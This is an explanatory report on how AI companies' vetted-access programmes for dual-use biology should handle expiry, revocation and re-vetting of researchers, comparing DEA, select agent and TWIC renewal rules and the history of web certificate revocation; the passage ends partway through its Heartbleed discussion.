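# Expiry, revocation and continuous re-vetting of researchers with vetted access to scientific AI

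## What vetted access to scientific AI is, and how a vetted status goes out of date

Vetted access to scientific AI means that an AI company lets researchers it has screened use capabilities that it withholds from the public. Most of these capabilities concern biology, such as designing proteins or planning experiments on viruses. OpenAI and Anthropic both had programmes of this kind for life scientists by the autumn of 2026. Each programme relies on a judgement about an organisation or a person at a particular time. People then change jobs, projects finish and passwords leak, so the judgement can become wrong within months while the access continues. Somebody has to decide how long the judgement should remain valid and how to tell others when it no longer holds.

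### Why companies restrict biology and then reopen it

Much of biology is dual-use, meaning that the same work can help make a medicine or a weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against, and the scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated components of snake venom that crash blood pressure in humans. It is hard to tell someone's purpose from their question alone, and Anthropic argues that sophisticated attackers exploit this by making dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

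When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a public version of its top-tier Mythos 5 model, in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology queries. A classifier, a smaller automated system that inspects requests, diverted them to a less capable model. The launch drew a swift backlash from AI researchers, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. By August Anthropic had retrained the classifier, which diverted about 85% fewer biology requests in the company's own tests. Queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked. By Anthropic's own account, this left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Vetted access is meant for scientists in those fields.

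OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* similarly acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". Vetting relaxes these safeguards for trusted users but doesn't remove them. Under the programme, OpenAI's models may give selected institutions more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but the company still blocks anything associated with weaponisation.

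It is less certain how much danger the restrictions avert. Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities unavailable anywhere else rests on the company's own assessments. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps up AI drug programme*, Anthropic also said in September 2026 that it had found examples where its systems could have been used to help develop biological weapons, a claim that met some scepticism. *BioTIER* (2026), which presents a test of whether models refuse dangerous biological requests, points to a gap between what models know on benchmarks and what people can do with them in a laboratory, though it allows that AI could provide some help. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, finds that developers and policymakers have not agreed on clear, consistently applied boundaries around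 the riskiest capabilities. It also cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries. With so many tools and no common boundary, two companies may well vet the same scientist for different things.

### Issuer, holder and provider

Suppose a virologist called Ana works at a university on viral shells for gene therapy. She uses a general language model from one company and an AI protein-design tool from another. Before either company lifts its restrictions, someone has to decide that Ana is a real scientist with a good reason to need this access. That decision is her *vetted status*. The body that vets her is the *issuer*, and Ana is the *holder*, although a holder can also be a team or an institution. To prove her status to a company that did not vet her, she needs a *credential*, a digital record that the company can check. Each company that gives her access because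 of her status is a *provider*.

If each company does its own vetting, it is both issuer and provider. Ana has to apply twice, and she has two statuses, each with its own history. If her university or a professional body issued one credential that both companies accepted, she would apply once, but both companies would depend on that issuer to tell them when something went wrong.

*Expiry* ends a researcher's status or credential on a date fixed in advance, and *revocation* withdraws it before that date. *Suspension* withdraws it temporarily while someone establishes the facts. *Propagation* carries any such change, including a later reinstatement, to every provider that relied on the status. *Revocation latency*, the measure that matters most for safety, is the time from the event that should end access to when the last provider ends it. If the event happens at time *t*₀ and provider *i*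 closes access at time *tᵢ*, the latency is the largest value of *tᵢ* − *t*₀ across all providers.

Because revocation latency is the largest of the delays, a single company can determine it. Suppose Ana leaves the university on 1 March. The language-model company hears about it a week later and closes her account that day. Nobody tells the protein-design company, so her access there runs until 31 December. The revocation latency is 305 days, despite the first company's prompt response.

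### The programmes of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI vets organisations. The application and terms in its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, as they stood in September 2026, cover its mainline models. An applicant must show a verifiable identity, an affiliation, authority to apply on the organisation's behalf, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The terms refer to an "access period" but give neither its length nor an expiry date.

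The terms rely on notice from the customer instead of a date. The customer must tell OpenAI of any material change to the information in its application, and the person who signs promises to do so in writing "immediately" on learning of one. Failing to report a change is a material breach of the contract. The customer also has 24 hours to report suspected or actual unauthorised access, misuse, compromise of access, or any violation of the terms. It attests that it has channels for reporting misconduct, basic controls against insider risk (including periodic access reviews and, where appropriate, background checks) and a named person who monitors use of the programme.

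OpenAI may suspend or terminate access at its sole discretion and without a refund, and it may demand further documents or assurances as a condition of continued access. In effect, it can re-vet a customer at any time, but the terms do not require it to do so on any schedule.

The weak point of this design is that people can report only the changes they know about. Ana's department may learn of her resignation months before the officer who signed the application does. If the application never named her, her departure may not even count as a change to it. The university must then rely on its own access reviews to control individual accounts, and the terms require only that these reviews be "periodic".

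OpenAI vets access to its specialised biology model, GPT‑Rosalind, in a similar way. According to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), OpenAI opened the model as a research preview to qualified enterprise customers in the United States in April 2026. On 11 September it ended the preview and made the model available to eligible organisations worldwide. The preview's application form, OpenAI's *Request access*, required each organisation to grant access only to individuals with a defined and approved need, and to revoke it in a "timely" way. OpenAI required a government ID check only for the person who submitted the form, and left the organisation to manage its other users.

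As of November 2026, Anthropic offers one model in two versions, Fable 5.2 for the public and Mythos 5.2 for vetted users. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, their results differ because Fable's safeguards intervene on some tasks. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable scores 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, which suggests that the safeguards affect only a small part of general scientific work. Life scientists get access to Mythos through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which also gives them Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive safeguards for biology. The programme grew out of work with the US government, and in late August Anthropic said that it had enrolled the first participants.

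Anthropic's page for Mythos 5.2 contains no renewal terms, so a scientist cannot tell from it how long access lasts. Anthropic does say that it retains data from Mythos models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring.

A single check can give a whole laboratory access. Under a separate Anthropic offer of free and discounted subscriptions for scientists, announced in August 2026, the company verifies a principal investigator, the scientist who heads a laboratory, who may then add the laboratory's researchers. At the time of the announcement, those subscriptions did not unlock restricted biology, so an error in the list would do little harm. In a programme for dual-use work, the same delegation would make every member's access depend on how carefully the investigator kept the list.

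Neither OpenAI's biology terms nor Anthropic's Mythos page mentions credentials from other providers. The companies could have a private arrangement, but under the published terms Ana has to satisfy each one separately. Those documents also don't commit either company to warn the other if it withdraws her access.

### What two proposals say about checking again

Carter and Butchello (2026) present the most detailed scheme for vetting users of biological AI in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks. They sort tools into four levels of risk and require more of users as the risk rises. They also require more of users who receive the full model, including its weights (the trained numbers that make it work), than of those who query a copy on the developer's servers through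 an application programming interface (API).

| Risk level of the tool | Who may receive the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | All users | All users |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | All users |
| 3, medium | Legitimate users with a reason for access | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires the tool | Legitimate users with a reason for access |

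The checks are cumulative. If users must only be identifiable and legitimate, the developer confirms their affiliation and either an email address or a phone number. If they must also have a reason for access, the developer might make a video call or inspect government ID, and look for publications or other signs of a scientific career. If they must also have a project, the developer checks documents such as a grant award and perhaps talks to a colleague who knows the plans.

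These pieces of evidence go out of date at different speeds. A grant has an end date. An institutional email address should stop working when the job ends, though that depends on the institution. A publication never expires, so Ana's list of papers shows that she once worked as a virologist but is little evidence of where she works now. Carter and Butchello's list of recommended checks gives no interval for repeating any of them. They do suggest that high-volume users could face additional verification, in which case heavy use would trigger a new check. They also warn that developers with few resources or high staff turnover could find even simple registration difficult to maintain.

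Two of their other points limit what any re-vetting scheme can do. Once a developer has released a full model openly, nobody can retrieve it, so an expiry date is useful mainly where the developer keeps the model on its own servers. They would have licences for the riskier tools forbid further sharing, and they mention protected hosting that prevents downloads. Measures of legitimacy also tend to favour scientists at wealthy, established institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. A scientist who struggled to prove her standing once would have to struggle again at every renewal.

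*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes three tiers of checks, modelled on the anti-money-laundering rules that require banks to identify their customers and watch for suspicious transactions. In the first tier, research institutions vouch for their own researchers and take responsibility for the vetting. In the second, software screens what the AI tools produce by comparing sequences with known ones and estimating their function. The third monitors researchers' behaviour for anomalies that do not fit their declared purpose.

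The monitoring tier checks researchers' conduct continuously, but not whether an institution still vouches for them. If Ana moves to another employer and carries on with the same kind of work, her behaviour will match her declared purpose and there will be nothing for the monitor to flag. Only the institution that vouched for her can report that it no longer does. Feldman and colleagues' abstract, which sets out the tiers, gives no interval for renewing the institution's endorsement and no procedure for withdrawing it. They maintain that existing institutional infrastructure is enough to implement the framework immediately. That may be true for the first vetting, but for withdrawal it depends on whether universities keep an accurate record of who has left.

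### How a vetted status becomes false

Ana's change of employer is probably the most common case. Her status depended on an affiliation she no longer has, and the biosafety office and supervisors there no longer oversee her work. She may be as trustworthy as before, and her new employer may be willing to vouch for her. The old employer is usually the first to know about such a move, but it has little reason of its own to tell an AI company.

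The end of a project is easier to foresee, since funding documents often give the date years ahead. If a provider granted access for a single project, the need for access ends with the project, even though nobody has done anything wrong. But projects overrun, and an expiry date copied from a grant can cut off a scientist who still has a legitimate experiment to finish.

Misconduct includes more than misuse of the tool. If Ana asks for help with a pathogen outside her approved purpose, the provider is well placed to notice. But she might also breach laboratory safety rules, which her university would discover and the provider would not. In both cases, the provider has to decide whether to suspend her access while the misconduct is suspected but not yet proven.

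If someone steals Ana's account, she still has her post, her project and her good record. The provider should therefore cancel the stolen credential and issue a new one, but leave her vetted status unchanged. It has to act fast, because a thief can misuse the account within an afternoon in ways a departing employee might never think of. OpenAI's 24-hour notice rule suits this case better than any yearly review could, but it helps only once somebody has noticed the theft.

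The last case is an error in the original vetting. Perhaps Ana's affiliation was invented, or a reviewer confused her with another scientist of the same name. No later event will alert the provider to the error, and if the provider only asks at renewal whether anything has changed, Ana can truthfully say no. Someone has to check the original evidence again. Because her status was wrong from the start, revocation latency is measured from when the provider first gave her access.

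A researcher can also lose access while their vetted status is still accurate. Claude Mythos 5 became unavailable to customers for a time, and Anthropic later restored it to a set of US organisations after the US government approved this. Such an interruption is not evidence about any researcher's status, so a provider that learned of it would be wrong to treat it as a revocation.

### The life of the decision and the life of the key

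The vetting decision is separate from the login or key that puts it into practice, and the two can last for different lengths of time. Ana's status might run for a year, while her web browser session might last a day before she has to enter her password again. She may also have an API key, a string of characters that her laboratory's software sends to identify the account. Such keys commonly work until someone deletes them.

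A researcher's vetted status and the credentials she logs in with can expire at different times. If Ana leaves and the company ends her status but nobody deletes her key, a script on a laboratory computer can keep sending queries. Her session can also lapse every night for a year without anyone reviewing her status. Entering a password each day shows that the person at the keyboard knows it, but not that she still works at the university, unless the login system checks a record that the university keeps up to date.

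Engineers can narrow the gap with a *short-lived credential*, one that lasts hours or days and that the issuer's system replaces automatically while the underlying status holds. A stolen copy soon stops working. Once the issuer ends the status, the replacements stop too, and the issuer doesn't have to warn any provider. But the automatic replacement depends on the issuer's records. If the university's records still list Ana as an employee in June, she will receive a new, valid credential every morning that month even though she no longer works there.

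Few writers have addressed this problem for AI access, and most of the experience comes from web security, medical licensing, university logins and government clearances. Five views have grown out of that experience. Supporters of fixed renewal dates would end every status on a day set in advance unless the holder shows that the facts still hold. Supporters of short-lived credentials would have issuers replace them every few days, so that an issuer could withdraw a status simply by not issuing the next credential. Supporters of immediate propagation want the issuer to notify every provider as soon as it revokes or suspends a status. Supporters of *continuous vetting* would run repeated automated checks of criminal, financial and other records, as the US government now does for people with security clearances. Others would monitor how the account is used rather than the researcher's private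 life.

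## The case for fixed renewal dates

With a fixed renewal date, access stops unless somebody shows that it should continue, whereas under OpenAI's terms it continues until somebody reports a change. If Ana's university forgets about her, the protein-design company still closes her account on the expiry date, without needing a message from the university or any other company. Revocation latency therefore can't exceed the length of the term, provided that every provider enforces the date.

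### What a renewal date achieves

A fixed renewal date lets everyone plan ahead. The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which registers anyone who handles controlled drugs, emails registrants about 60 days before their registration expires, and most can apply to renew from then on. A laboratory can put the date in its calendar alongside grant end dates and freezer maintenance.

Renewal also intrudes less on a scientist's privacy than continuous vetting does. The issuer might ask Ana for evidence once a year and otherwise leave her alone. This could affect who applies. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees warned that some scientists may be reluctant to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests will make them targets of funding cuts or intimidation.

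With a fixed renewal date, the holder has to justify keeping access, so grants that everyone has forgotten lapse. For *Controlled Substances* (2016), the US Government Accountability Office compared the DEA's list of about 1.4 million individual registrations with other government records. It found 764 registrants who were potentially ineligible in March 2014 because they had died, had lost their state authority to handle the drugs, or were in prison for drug felonies. By law a registration ends when the registrant dies, according to the copy of the statute on CustomsMobile, but it can stay on the list if nobody reports the death. An expiry date removes it even then, because dead registrants don't normally apply for renewal.

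A renewal date also lets the issuer apply new rules to existing holders. When the US Congress required practitioners registered with the DEA to complete eight hours of training on substance use disorders, it gave existing registrants until their next renewal to comply. Their registrations last three years, so the requirement would reach all of them within that time. AI companies will probably need something similar, because a scientist they vetted for one model may ask to use a much more capable one a year later. If the scientist's status had no end date, the old decision would apply to the new model unless the company chose to reopen it.

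### How long existing approvals last

Governments have set renewal periods for many kinds of sensitive access. The table compares nine of them. Select agents are the pathogens and toxins that the US government regulates because they could severely threaten public health. A Transportation Worker Identification Credential (TWIC) lets a worker enter secure areas of US ports and ships without an escort. UK accredited researchers may work with de-identified official data. The controlled-access data of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) include human genomes.

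The select agent rules come from *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments*, and the DEA rules come from *Application for registration; time for application; expiration date; registration for independent activities*. Both are in eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. The term of a TWIC comes from a copy of the rule on the J. J. Keller Compliance Network, and TSA's *TWIC® FAQs* confirm the duty to report. The last five rows give customary terms, which the responsible bodies may have changed.

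| Status | How long it lasts | What the issuer rechecks | What people must report in between | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US select agent access | Up to 3 years | Whether the person falls into a barred category, such as people with serious criminal convictions | The laboratory reports at once if it ends the person's access, and why | eCFR, August 2026 |
| DEA registration, researchers | 1 year | A new application; Schedule I research also needs an approved protocol | Changes of email address | eCFR, June 2026 |
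| DEA registration, practitioners | 3 years | The practitioner's answers about state licences and background | Changes of email address | eCFR, June 2026 |
| TWIC card | 5 years, or less for some visa holders | The same information as in the first application | Disqualifying charges, convictions and some mental-health rulings; the holder surrenders the card | J. J. Keller Compliance Network; TSA |
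| US nuclear plant access without an escort | 5 years; 3 for some sensitive jobs | Criminal and credit history | Arrests and other legal actions | Customary term |
| US security clearances before reform | 5 years for Top Secret, 10 for Secret, 15 for Confidential | A new background investigation | Arrests, foreign contacts, serious debts | Customary term |
| UK security clearances | 7 years for Developed Vetting, up to 10 for Security Check | A new questionnaire and record checks | Changes in personal circumstances | Customary term |
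| UK accredited researchers | 5 years | Qualifications, experience and training | Breaches of the conditions of access | Customary term |
| NIH controlled-access genomic data | 1 year | Progress on the approved project and continued need for the data | Data breaches; a move to another institution | Customary term |

The DEA's periods are those in force on 9 June 2026. eCFR's *Registration of Manufacturers, Distributors, and Dispensers of Controlled Substances* shows that the DEA changed some provisions in July, possibly including these periods.

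### Risk, cost or habit

Risk explains some of the differences in renewal periods within a scheme. The US government reinvestigated people with Top Secret clearances more often than people with Secret ones, and the UK reviews its most intensively vetted staff sooner than the rest. Between schemes, though, higher risk does not reliably mean more frequent renewal. A researcher who studies Schedule V drugs, which US law treats as the controlled drugs least open to abuse, must renew every year. Someone approved to handle Ebola virus renews every three years, although a laboratory that holds Ebola must also assess its staff between renewals.

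Administration seems to explain more of the DEA's choices. A practitioner pays $888 for three years and a researcher pays $296 for one, so both pay $296 a year. Congress allows registrations for dispensing drugs to last between one and three years, according to the statute on GovInfo, and the DEA gives practitioners the maximum. It also sorts new registrants into twelve groups, one for each month, whose registrations expire together. As a result, a researcher's first registration can last from three months to almost fifteen, and a practitioner's from 28 to 39 months. The month has no bearing on a registrant's risk, and the grouping is presumably meant to spread the paperwork over the year.

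The US government shortened the term of approval for access to select agents from five years to three so that it could more quickly identify people who had fallen into a barred category, according to *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012), from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). A working group set up by presidential order had recommended the change, and the FBI, which would handle the checks, supported it. Commenters objected that it would add work for scientists, institutions and the FBI, and that slow approvals would delay research. CDC replied that it had been processing the checks on a three-year basis since June 2011 and had noticed no increase in its burden.

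That reply is weaker than it sounds. If the shorter term applied only to approvals granted from June 2011, the first renewals under it would not be due until June 2014, and CDC was writing in October 2012. Cutting a term from five years to three eventually raises the number of renewals by two thirds. CDC's explanation also contains no estimate of how many unfit people the extra checks would find. So the change was a response to risk, but officials seem to have chosen three years over two or four by judgement rather than calculation.

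Approval periods seem to depend on what the issuer checks. Approvals tied to a project, such as those for NIH data and research on Schedule I drugs, tend to last a year, while those based on a person's record last three to fifteen years. Most people's criminal records change slowly, but their research plans and employers change fast. The UK accredits researchers for five years but approves each project separately, so a researcher can stay accredited without having any data to work on.

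Vetted access to AI depends on both lasting and changeable facts about a researcher. Ana's identity and training will hardly change in five years, but her post and her project could both end within one. A single five-year term would suit her identity and training, which least need checking, but would be too long for her post and project.

### What a longer period costs

The longer the term, the more people keep their access after they stop meeting the conditions for it. Their number can be estimated roughly. Suppose that *N* people hold a status, that a share λ of them stop meeting its conditions each year, and that each holder renews every *T* years. Suppose also that renewal catches everyone who no longer qualifies. People can stop qualifying at any point in the term, so they keep their access for an average of *T*/2 years afterwards. Since λ*N* people stop qualifying each year, about λ*NT*/2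 people are wrongly approved at any moment, which is a share of λ*T*/2.

Real renewals miss people. If each one catches only a share *d* of unfit holders, anyone it misses keeps their access for another full term. The average number of misses before a catch is (1 − *d*)/*d*. The average time for which an unfit person keeps access is therefore

*T*/2 + *T*(1 − *d*)/*d* = *T*(1/*d* − 1/2).

The next table applies this to 10,000 holders, of whom 1% become unfit each year. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has published a measured rate for researchers with access to restricted AI.

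| Time between renewals | Renewals per year | Wrongly approved if renewal catches everyone | Wrongly approved if renewal catches half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3,333 | 150 | 450 |
| 1 year | 10,000 | 50 | 150 |
| 6 months | 20,000 | 25 | 75 |

A thorough check every three years leaves 150 people wrongly approved, the same number as a yearly check that misses half of those it should catch. By checking thoroughly, the issuer can get the same result with a third as many checks.

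Shortening the term also brings diminishing returns. If renewals are thorough, moving from three years to one requires 6,667 extra renewals a year and reduces the number of wrongly approved people by 100, or about 67 extra renewals per person. Moving from one year to six months requires another 10,000 renewals a year and reduces the number by only 25, or 400 extra renewals per person.

An issuer can turn this into a rule for choosing *T*. Let *c* be the cost of one renewal and *h* the expected harm from one unfit person keeping access for a year. With thorough renewals, the total yearly cost is *cN*/*T* + *h*λ*NT*/2, which is smallest when

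*T* = √(2*c*/(*h*λ)).

If 1% of holders become unfit each year, yearly renewal is best when a year of wrongful access does 200 times as much expected harm as a renewal costs, and a three-year term is best when it does about 22 times as much. Because of the square root, a tool four times as dangerous should have a term half as long. The expected harm, *h*, is hard to estimate because almost every unfit holder would do no harm and one might do a great deal. Still, an issuer that picks three years is implicitly putting a value on *h*, and it could state that value and let others dispute it.

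GAO's study found 764 potentially ineligible registrants, about 0.05% of the list. If three-yearly renewals had caught everyone who became ineligible, this would imply an annual rate of only about 0.04%, well below the 1% figure. If renewals missed some people, the true rate would be lower still. But GAO was looking for death, lost licences and prison. It didn't check whether doctors had changed hospitals, which usually doesn't affect whether they may prescribe.

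For Ana, a change of employer matters a great deal, and many junior scientists work on short contracts. If one researcher in five moved each year, the simple formula would count 3,000 of 10,000 holders as unfit under three-year terms, though most would be respectable scientists who had changed jobs. This figure is somewhat too high, because someone who has already moved cannot become unfit a second time. The exact share, 1 − (1 − e^(−λ*T*))/(λ*T*), gives about 2,480 people with three-year terms and about 940 with yearly renewal.

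The burden of yearly renewal looks manageable for a group of this size. The DEA's Registration Program Specialists reviewed 672,363 applications in three years, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Drug Enforcement Administration’s Registration Process for Medical Practitioners* (2026). The agency had 81 of these specialists in July 2025, which works out at roughly 2,800 a year each. At that pace, four people could handle 10,000 yearly renewals. This comparison understates the work, because the auditors thought the DEA's reviews needed better quality control, and checking a research project takes longer than looking up a medical licence.

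Small developers would find renewals harder to handle, as Carter and Butchello warned. A university laboratory that has released one protein-design tool may have nobody to process even fifty renewals. It would do better with an outside issuer or a shared platform of the kind they recommend.

### Renewals that check nothing

The strongest evidence against renewal dates comes from the DEA, which has had them for decades. GAO found in 2016 that the agency had no process for verifying a registrant's state licence or criminal background after the first registration. A practitioner could keep renewing on the basis of the original check unless they or the state reported a problem.

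In December 2020 the DEA began to load licensing and disciplinary records from the Federation of State Medical Boards into its database, although these don't cover dentists, pharmacists or vets. Yet ten years after GAO's report, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that the DEA's computer system had approved about 1.5 million renewals between fiscal years 2022 and 2024 with no further review by a specialist or investigator. That is around 70% of all applications the agency received, including new ones. When the auditors asked for the risk assessment behind this arrangement, DEA officials could not find one.

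The DEA disputes that the process is automatic, saying that practitioners must complete a six-part online form about their licences and background, under a warning about the legal penalties for false statements. The auditors answered that they had taken the term "auto-approved" from the DEA's own documents. Either way, an applicant who lies on the form or misunderstands a question may well get through. The training requirement has the same weakness. Practitioners tick a box to confirm that they have done the eight hours, and the DEA asks for no certificate unless it opens an investigation.

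How much harm this did is harder to establish. The auditors looked up 300 practitioners and found that 297 had active state licences, while three still held DEA registrations although their state licences had expired. Eight had arrests and periods of probation on their licensing records. The DEA's own procedures called for further review of these eight, but it had referred only two. When the agency reviewed the other six in February 2026, it reported no adverse action over their handling of controlled drugs. The auditors chose the sample by judgement, not at random, so its rates cannot be applied to all 1.9 million practitioners. The sample does suggest that most people who renew without scrutiny are fit to do so, which is also why an issuer can neglect the scrutiny for years before anyone notices.

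A renewal based only on the applicant's word has a low *d* in the formula. It catches people who have died, lost interest or are unwilling to lie. Repeating it doesn't help much with the others. The calculation above assumes that each renewal is an independent chance to catch someone, but a person who gave a false answer last year will probably give the same one this year.

The issuer can fix this by checking at least one fact with somebody other than the applicant. In Ana's case, it could ask her university whether she still works there and the funder whether the grant is still active. It could then examine a random sample of renewals in full, much as the auditors recommended that the DEA test its specialists' work. A TWIC holder must supply the same information at renewal as in the first application, according to eCFR's *Applicant information required for TWIC security threat assessment*.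 The copy of the rule on CustomsMobile also requires applicants to declare disqualifying convictions from the previous seven years. Because the card lasts five years, a conviction early in one term still falls within the seven-year period at the next renewal.

### Interrupted research, and terms tied to projects

A renewal that checks real facts takes time, and if the issuer is slow, Ana may lose access in the middle of an experiment through no fault of her own. Commenters raised this worry about select agents in 2012, and it is more serious for a company that has just opened a vetting programme and has a queue of new applicants.

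Most of the risk comes from avoidable choices in how an issuer runs renewals. The issuer can open applications well before the expiry date and stagger renewal dates, as the DEA does, so that too many researchers don't apply at once. If Ana applies on time with complete evidence, the issuer can extend her access for a few weeks while it decides. It should cap that extension, or a backlog will let her access continue indefinitely. If her access does lapse, the provider can move her to the public version of the model, which won't help with restricted virology but can still help her write code and analyse data.

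Where access depends on a specific project, as it does for full copies of the riskiest tools in Carter and Butchello's scheme, the issuer could set it to expire when the grant ends, when the researcher's contract ends, or after perhaps one year, whichever comes first. If the grant overruns, a letter from the funder would be enough to extend access up to the one-year limit. Ana would then face a full review only once a year, or when something important about her work had changed.

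Under the TWIC rule, for example, certain visa holders' cards expire when their immigration status does or when they stop working for their employer, whatever the printed date. For people who get a card based on an earlier, comparable security check, the five years run from the date on the earlier credential, so they can't extend an old check by exchanging it for a new card. AI companies that accept each other's vetting would need a similar provision. Otherwise a researcher could have her identity checked in January, use that status to gain access from a second company in December, and start another full year there with no new evidence.

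The visa rule has a flaw, however. A worker who has lost his job may still carry a card with a printed expiry date three years away, and a guard who checks only the date will let him in. The issuer can put an end date known in advance, such as the last day of a grant, into the credential, where every provider will see it, but it can't do the same for a resignation that nobody knows about yet. The rules for select agents deal with one such event by making laboratories audit the stocks under a principal investigator's control when that investigator leaves, though somebody still has to tell the people responsible for the audit about the departure.

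Manual renewal can shorten this gap only so far. With a one-year term, a scientist who resigns the day after renewing keeps access for almost twelve months. To cut that to a week at most, an issuer with 10,000 researchers would have to process 520,000 renewals a year. At the pace of the DEA's specialists, that would take nearly 190 full-time staff, and every researcher would have to prove their employment each week.

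## The case for credentials that last days, and why web certificate revocation failed

Software can renew a credential far more often than a person can. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free security certificates to websites, has offered certificates that last 160 hours, just over six days, since January 2026 (McPherrin, *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, 2026). The website's own software can replace each certificate before it expires. The industry turned to such short lifetimes because its attempts to revoke certificates early had mostly failed over some twenty-five years. The reasons for that failure are relevant to anyone who plans to revoke researchers' access, although some don't apply to AI companies.

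### What a web certificate is

When Ana opens her bank's website, her browser has to check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. The bank's server sends a *certificate*, a digital file that ties the bank's domain name to a public key. The server uses the matching private key to prove that the certificate is its own. A *certificate authority* (CA) signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the domain, for example by asking them to post a particular string of characters on the site. The CA is the issuer and the website is the holder. The browser is in the provider's position because it relies on the CA's check.

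Every certificate has an expiry date. If someone steals the private key before then, the thief can pose as the bank until the certificate expires, unless the bank asks the CA to revoke it. But revocation doesn't change the certificate itself, so the thief's copy still looks valid. APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026) explains that in the traditional system, the only record of a revocation is an entry in a separate list that the CA publishes. (The CA must never delete that entry to restore a certificate. It has to issue a new one.) The browser therefore needs some other way to learn of the revocation, and engineers have tried several.

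### Lists, queries and staples

The oldest method is the *certificate revocation list* (CRL), a signed file of the serial numbers of revoked certificates. The browser downloads the file and looks for the certificate's number. Designers of digital credentials have since borrowed the idea for their status lists.

CRLs grew too large for this. For *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (2015), Liu, Tome and colleagues downloaded 2,800 of them every day for six months. Half were under 900 bytes, but those covered few certificates. The median certificate's list was 51 KB, and the largest list, from Apple, was 76 MB and held over 2.6 million entries. A browser had to fetch the whole file to look up one entry, and 95% of the lists expired within a day, so it could seldom reuse its copy for long. The lists were expensive for CAs too. In *Clubcards for the WebPKI* (2025),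 Schanck cites an estimate that a wave of revocations in 2014 added $400,000 to one CA's monthly bandwidth bill.

In 1999 engineers standardised an alternative, the *Online Certificate Status Protocol* (OCSP). The browser sends the CA the serial number of a single certificate, and the CA returns a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown", usually in less than 1 KB. The query reveals to the CA which website someone at a particular internet address is visiting. Aas (2025) points out in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* that even a CA that means to keep no records could retain this information by accident, or a court could compel the CA to collect it. The queries were also usually unencrypted, so others on the network could read them.

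OCSP answers could also be days out of date. In *The Slow Death of OCSP* (2025), Ristić surveyed several popular CAs and found that they prepared their answers in advance and made them valid for about seven days. A thief could keep using a stolen certificate until an earlier "good" answer expired.

With *stapling*, the website fetches the CA's answer and sends it along with the certificate. The browser doesn't have to contact the CA about the site's certificate, which protects the visitor's privacy and saves time. But website administrators had to switch stapling on, and few did. Liu and colleagues found in March 2015 that only about 3% of certificates were served entirely by servers that supported it. Netcraft's *Certificate revocation* reports 24% in its own survey of websites. The two probably counted different sites, since Liu and colleagues also cite about 20% for popular ones.

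Stapling alone doesn't stop a thief, who can leave the staple off. The remedy was *must-staple*, a mark in the certificate that tells the browser to reject the certificate unless a fresh answer is attached. Firefox supported the mark, but Chrome and Safari never did. Ristić suspects this was because Apache and Nginx, two popular web server programs, handled stapling poorly. *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* (Aas, 2024) gives the lack of browser support as a reason Let's Encrypt dropped must-staple, and adds that stapling in popular servers created serious risks of downtime.

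### Why failing open defeats the check

If a browser checks whether a certificate has been revoked and gets no response, it can *fail open* and load the page, or *fail closed* and block it. Browsers mostly failed open. This is usually sensible, because most failed checks have innocent causes, such as a CA's server being down or hotel wi-fi blocking all traffic until the guest logs in. A browser that blocked the page would also seem broken to users if a rival loaded it.

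Suppose a thief has stolen the bank's private key and the bank has revoked the certificate. To use the key against Ana, the thief has to get between her and the bank, perhaps by controlling the wi-fi in a café. When he presents the revoked certificate, her browser sends a query to the CA, and he blocks it. The browser gets no answer, fails open and shows her his copy of the bank's site. He needs no extra access to block the query, because he already controls her connection. Chrome stopped making most of these queries in 2012, and Ristić thinks that was right, since they offered no protection against an active attacker.

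Failing closed would have stopped the thief, but it would also have blocked connections to legitimate sites whenever a CA failed to answer. At its peak in 2025, Let's Encrypt handled more than 140,000 OCSP queries a second. If one in a thousand had gone unanswered and every browser had failed closed, browsers would have refused 140 connections a second, or about 12 million a day, nearly all to legitimate sites. Liu and colleagues still preferred failing closed, arguing that it would alert users to the risk and pressure CAs with unreliable services. Those CAs could use existing techniques for distributing web content to keep their answers available.

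### Heartbleed

Revocation also depends on someone requesting it. In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used encryption software OpenSSL. It let an attacker read up to 64 KB of a server's memory at a time without leaving a trace in the software's logs, and that memory could contain the server's private key. By one estimate, up to 17% of secure web servers were vulnerable. The administrator of each vulnerable server needed to repair the software, obtain a certificate with a new key and revoke the old certificate. Because administrators all learned of the flaw at about the same time, researchers could measure how quickly they acted.

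Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues, in *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, studied 628,692 valid certificates from the million most popular web domains. They used 28 roughly weekly scans of the internet and developed a test that could identify servers that had been vulnerable, even after their owners had repaired them. Three weeks after the announcement of Heartbleed, owners had not replaced 73% of the vulnerable certificates and had not revoked 87%. Of the certificates that owners replaced because of Heartbleed, they left 60% unrevoked. A fifth of those old certificates had at least two years left before they expired.

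The researchers fitted a curve to the share of vulnerable certificates that owners had still not revoked *x* days after the announcement:

0.830 + 0.179e^(−0.073*x*).

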